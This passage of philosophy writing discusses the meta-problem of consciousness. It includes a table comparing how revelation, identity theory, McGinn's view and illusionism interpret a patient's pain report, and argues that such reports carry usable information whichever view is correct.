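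In *The Hard Problem Isn’t Getting Any Easier*, White (2021) argues that each of the main positions on the hard problem can explain why people find consciousness puzzling, and that we have no way to tell which explanation is right. For instance, David Papineau's *Response to Chalmers' 'The Meta-Problem of Consciousness'* defends an explanation based on ordinary physicalism. White may be too pessimistic, since experiments could show that some of these explanations get the psychology wrong. But an illusionist and a realist could agree on all of the psychology and still disagree about whether anyone feels pain.

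### Using a report without agreeing about experience

A patient might say, "My head is throbbing, and this can't just be something in my brain." Philosophers will judge each half of her remark according to what they think introspection can reveal.

| View | "My head is throbbing" | "This can't just be something in my brain" |
|---|---|---|
| Revelation | Evidence of what the pain essentially is | Evidence that the pain is not a brain process |
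| Place, Armstrong and Churchland | Evidence of an experience that is also a brain process | A mistake about what introspection can rule out |
| McGinn in 1989 | Evidence of an experience | A sign that she cannot grasp the link |
| Strong illusionism | Behaviour caused by a state she misrepresents | More behaviour for the theory to explain |

A doctor could use the first half of her remark whichever of these views is correct. If people say "throbbing" mainly when a particular physical process is going on, the word carries information about that process. Lashley's drawings would have given the same estimate of the wave's speed whether or not his aura had any phenomenal character. An illusionist can therefore still ask patients what their pain is like, as Dennett's heterophenomenology allows, but will not accept their answers as evidence that the pain has phenomenal character.
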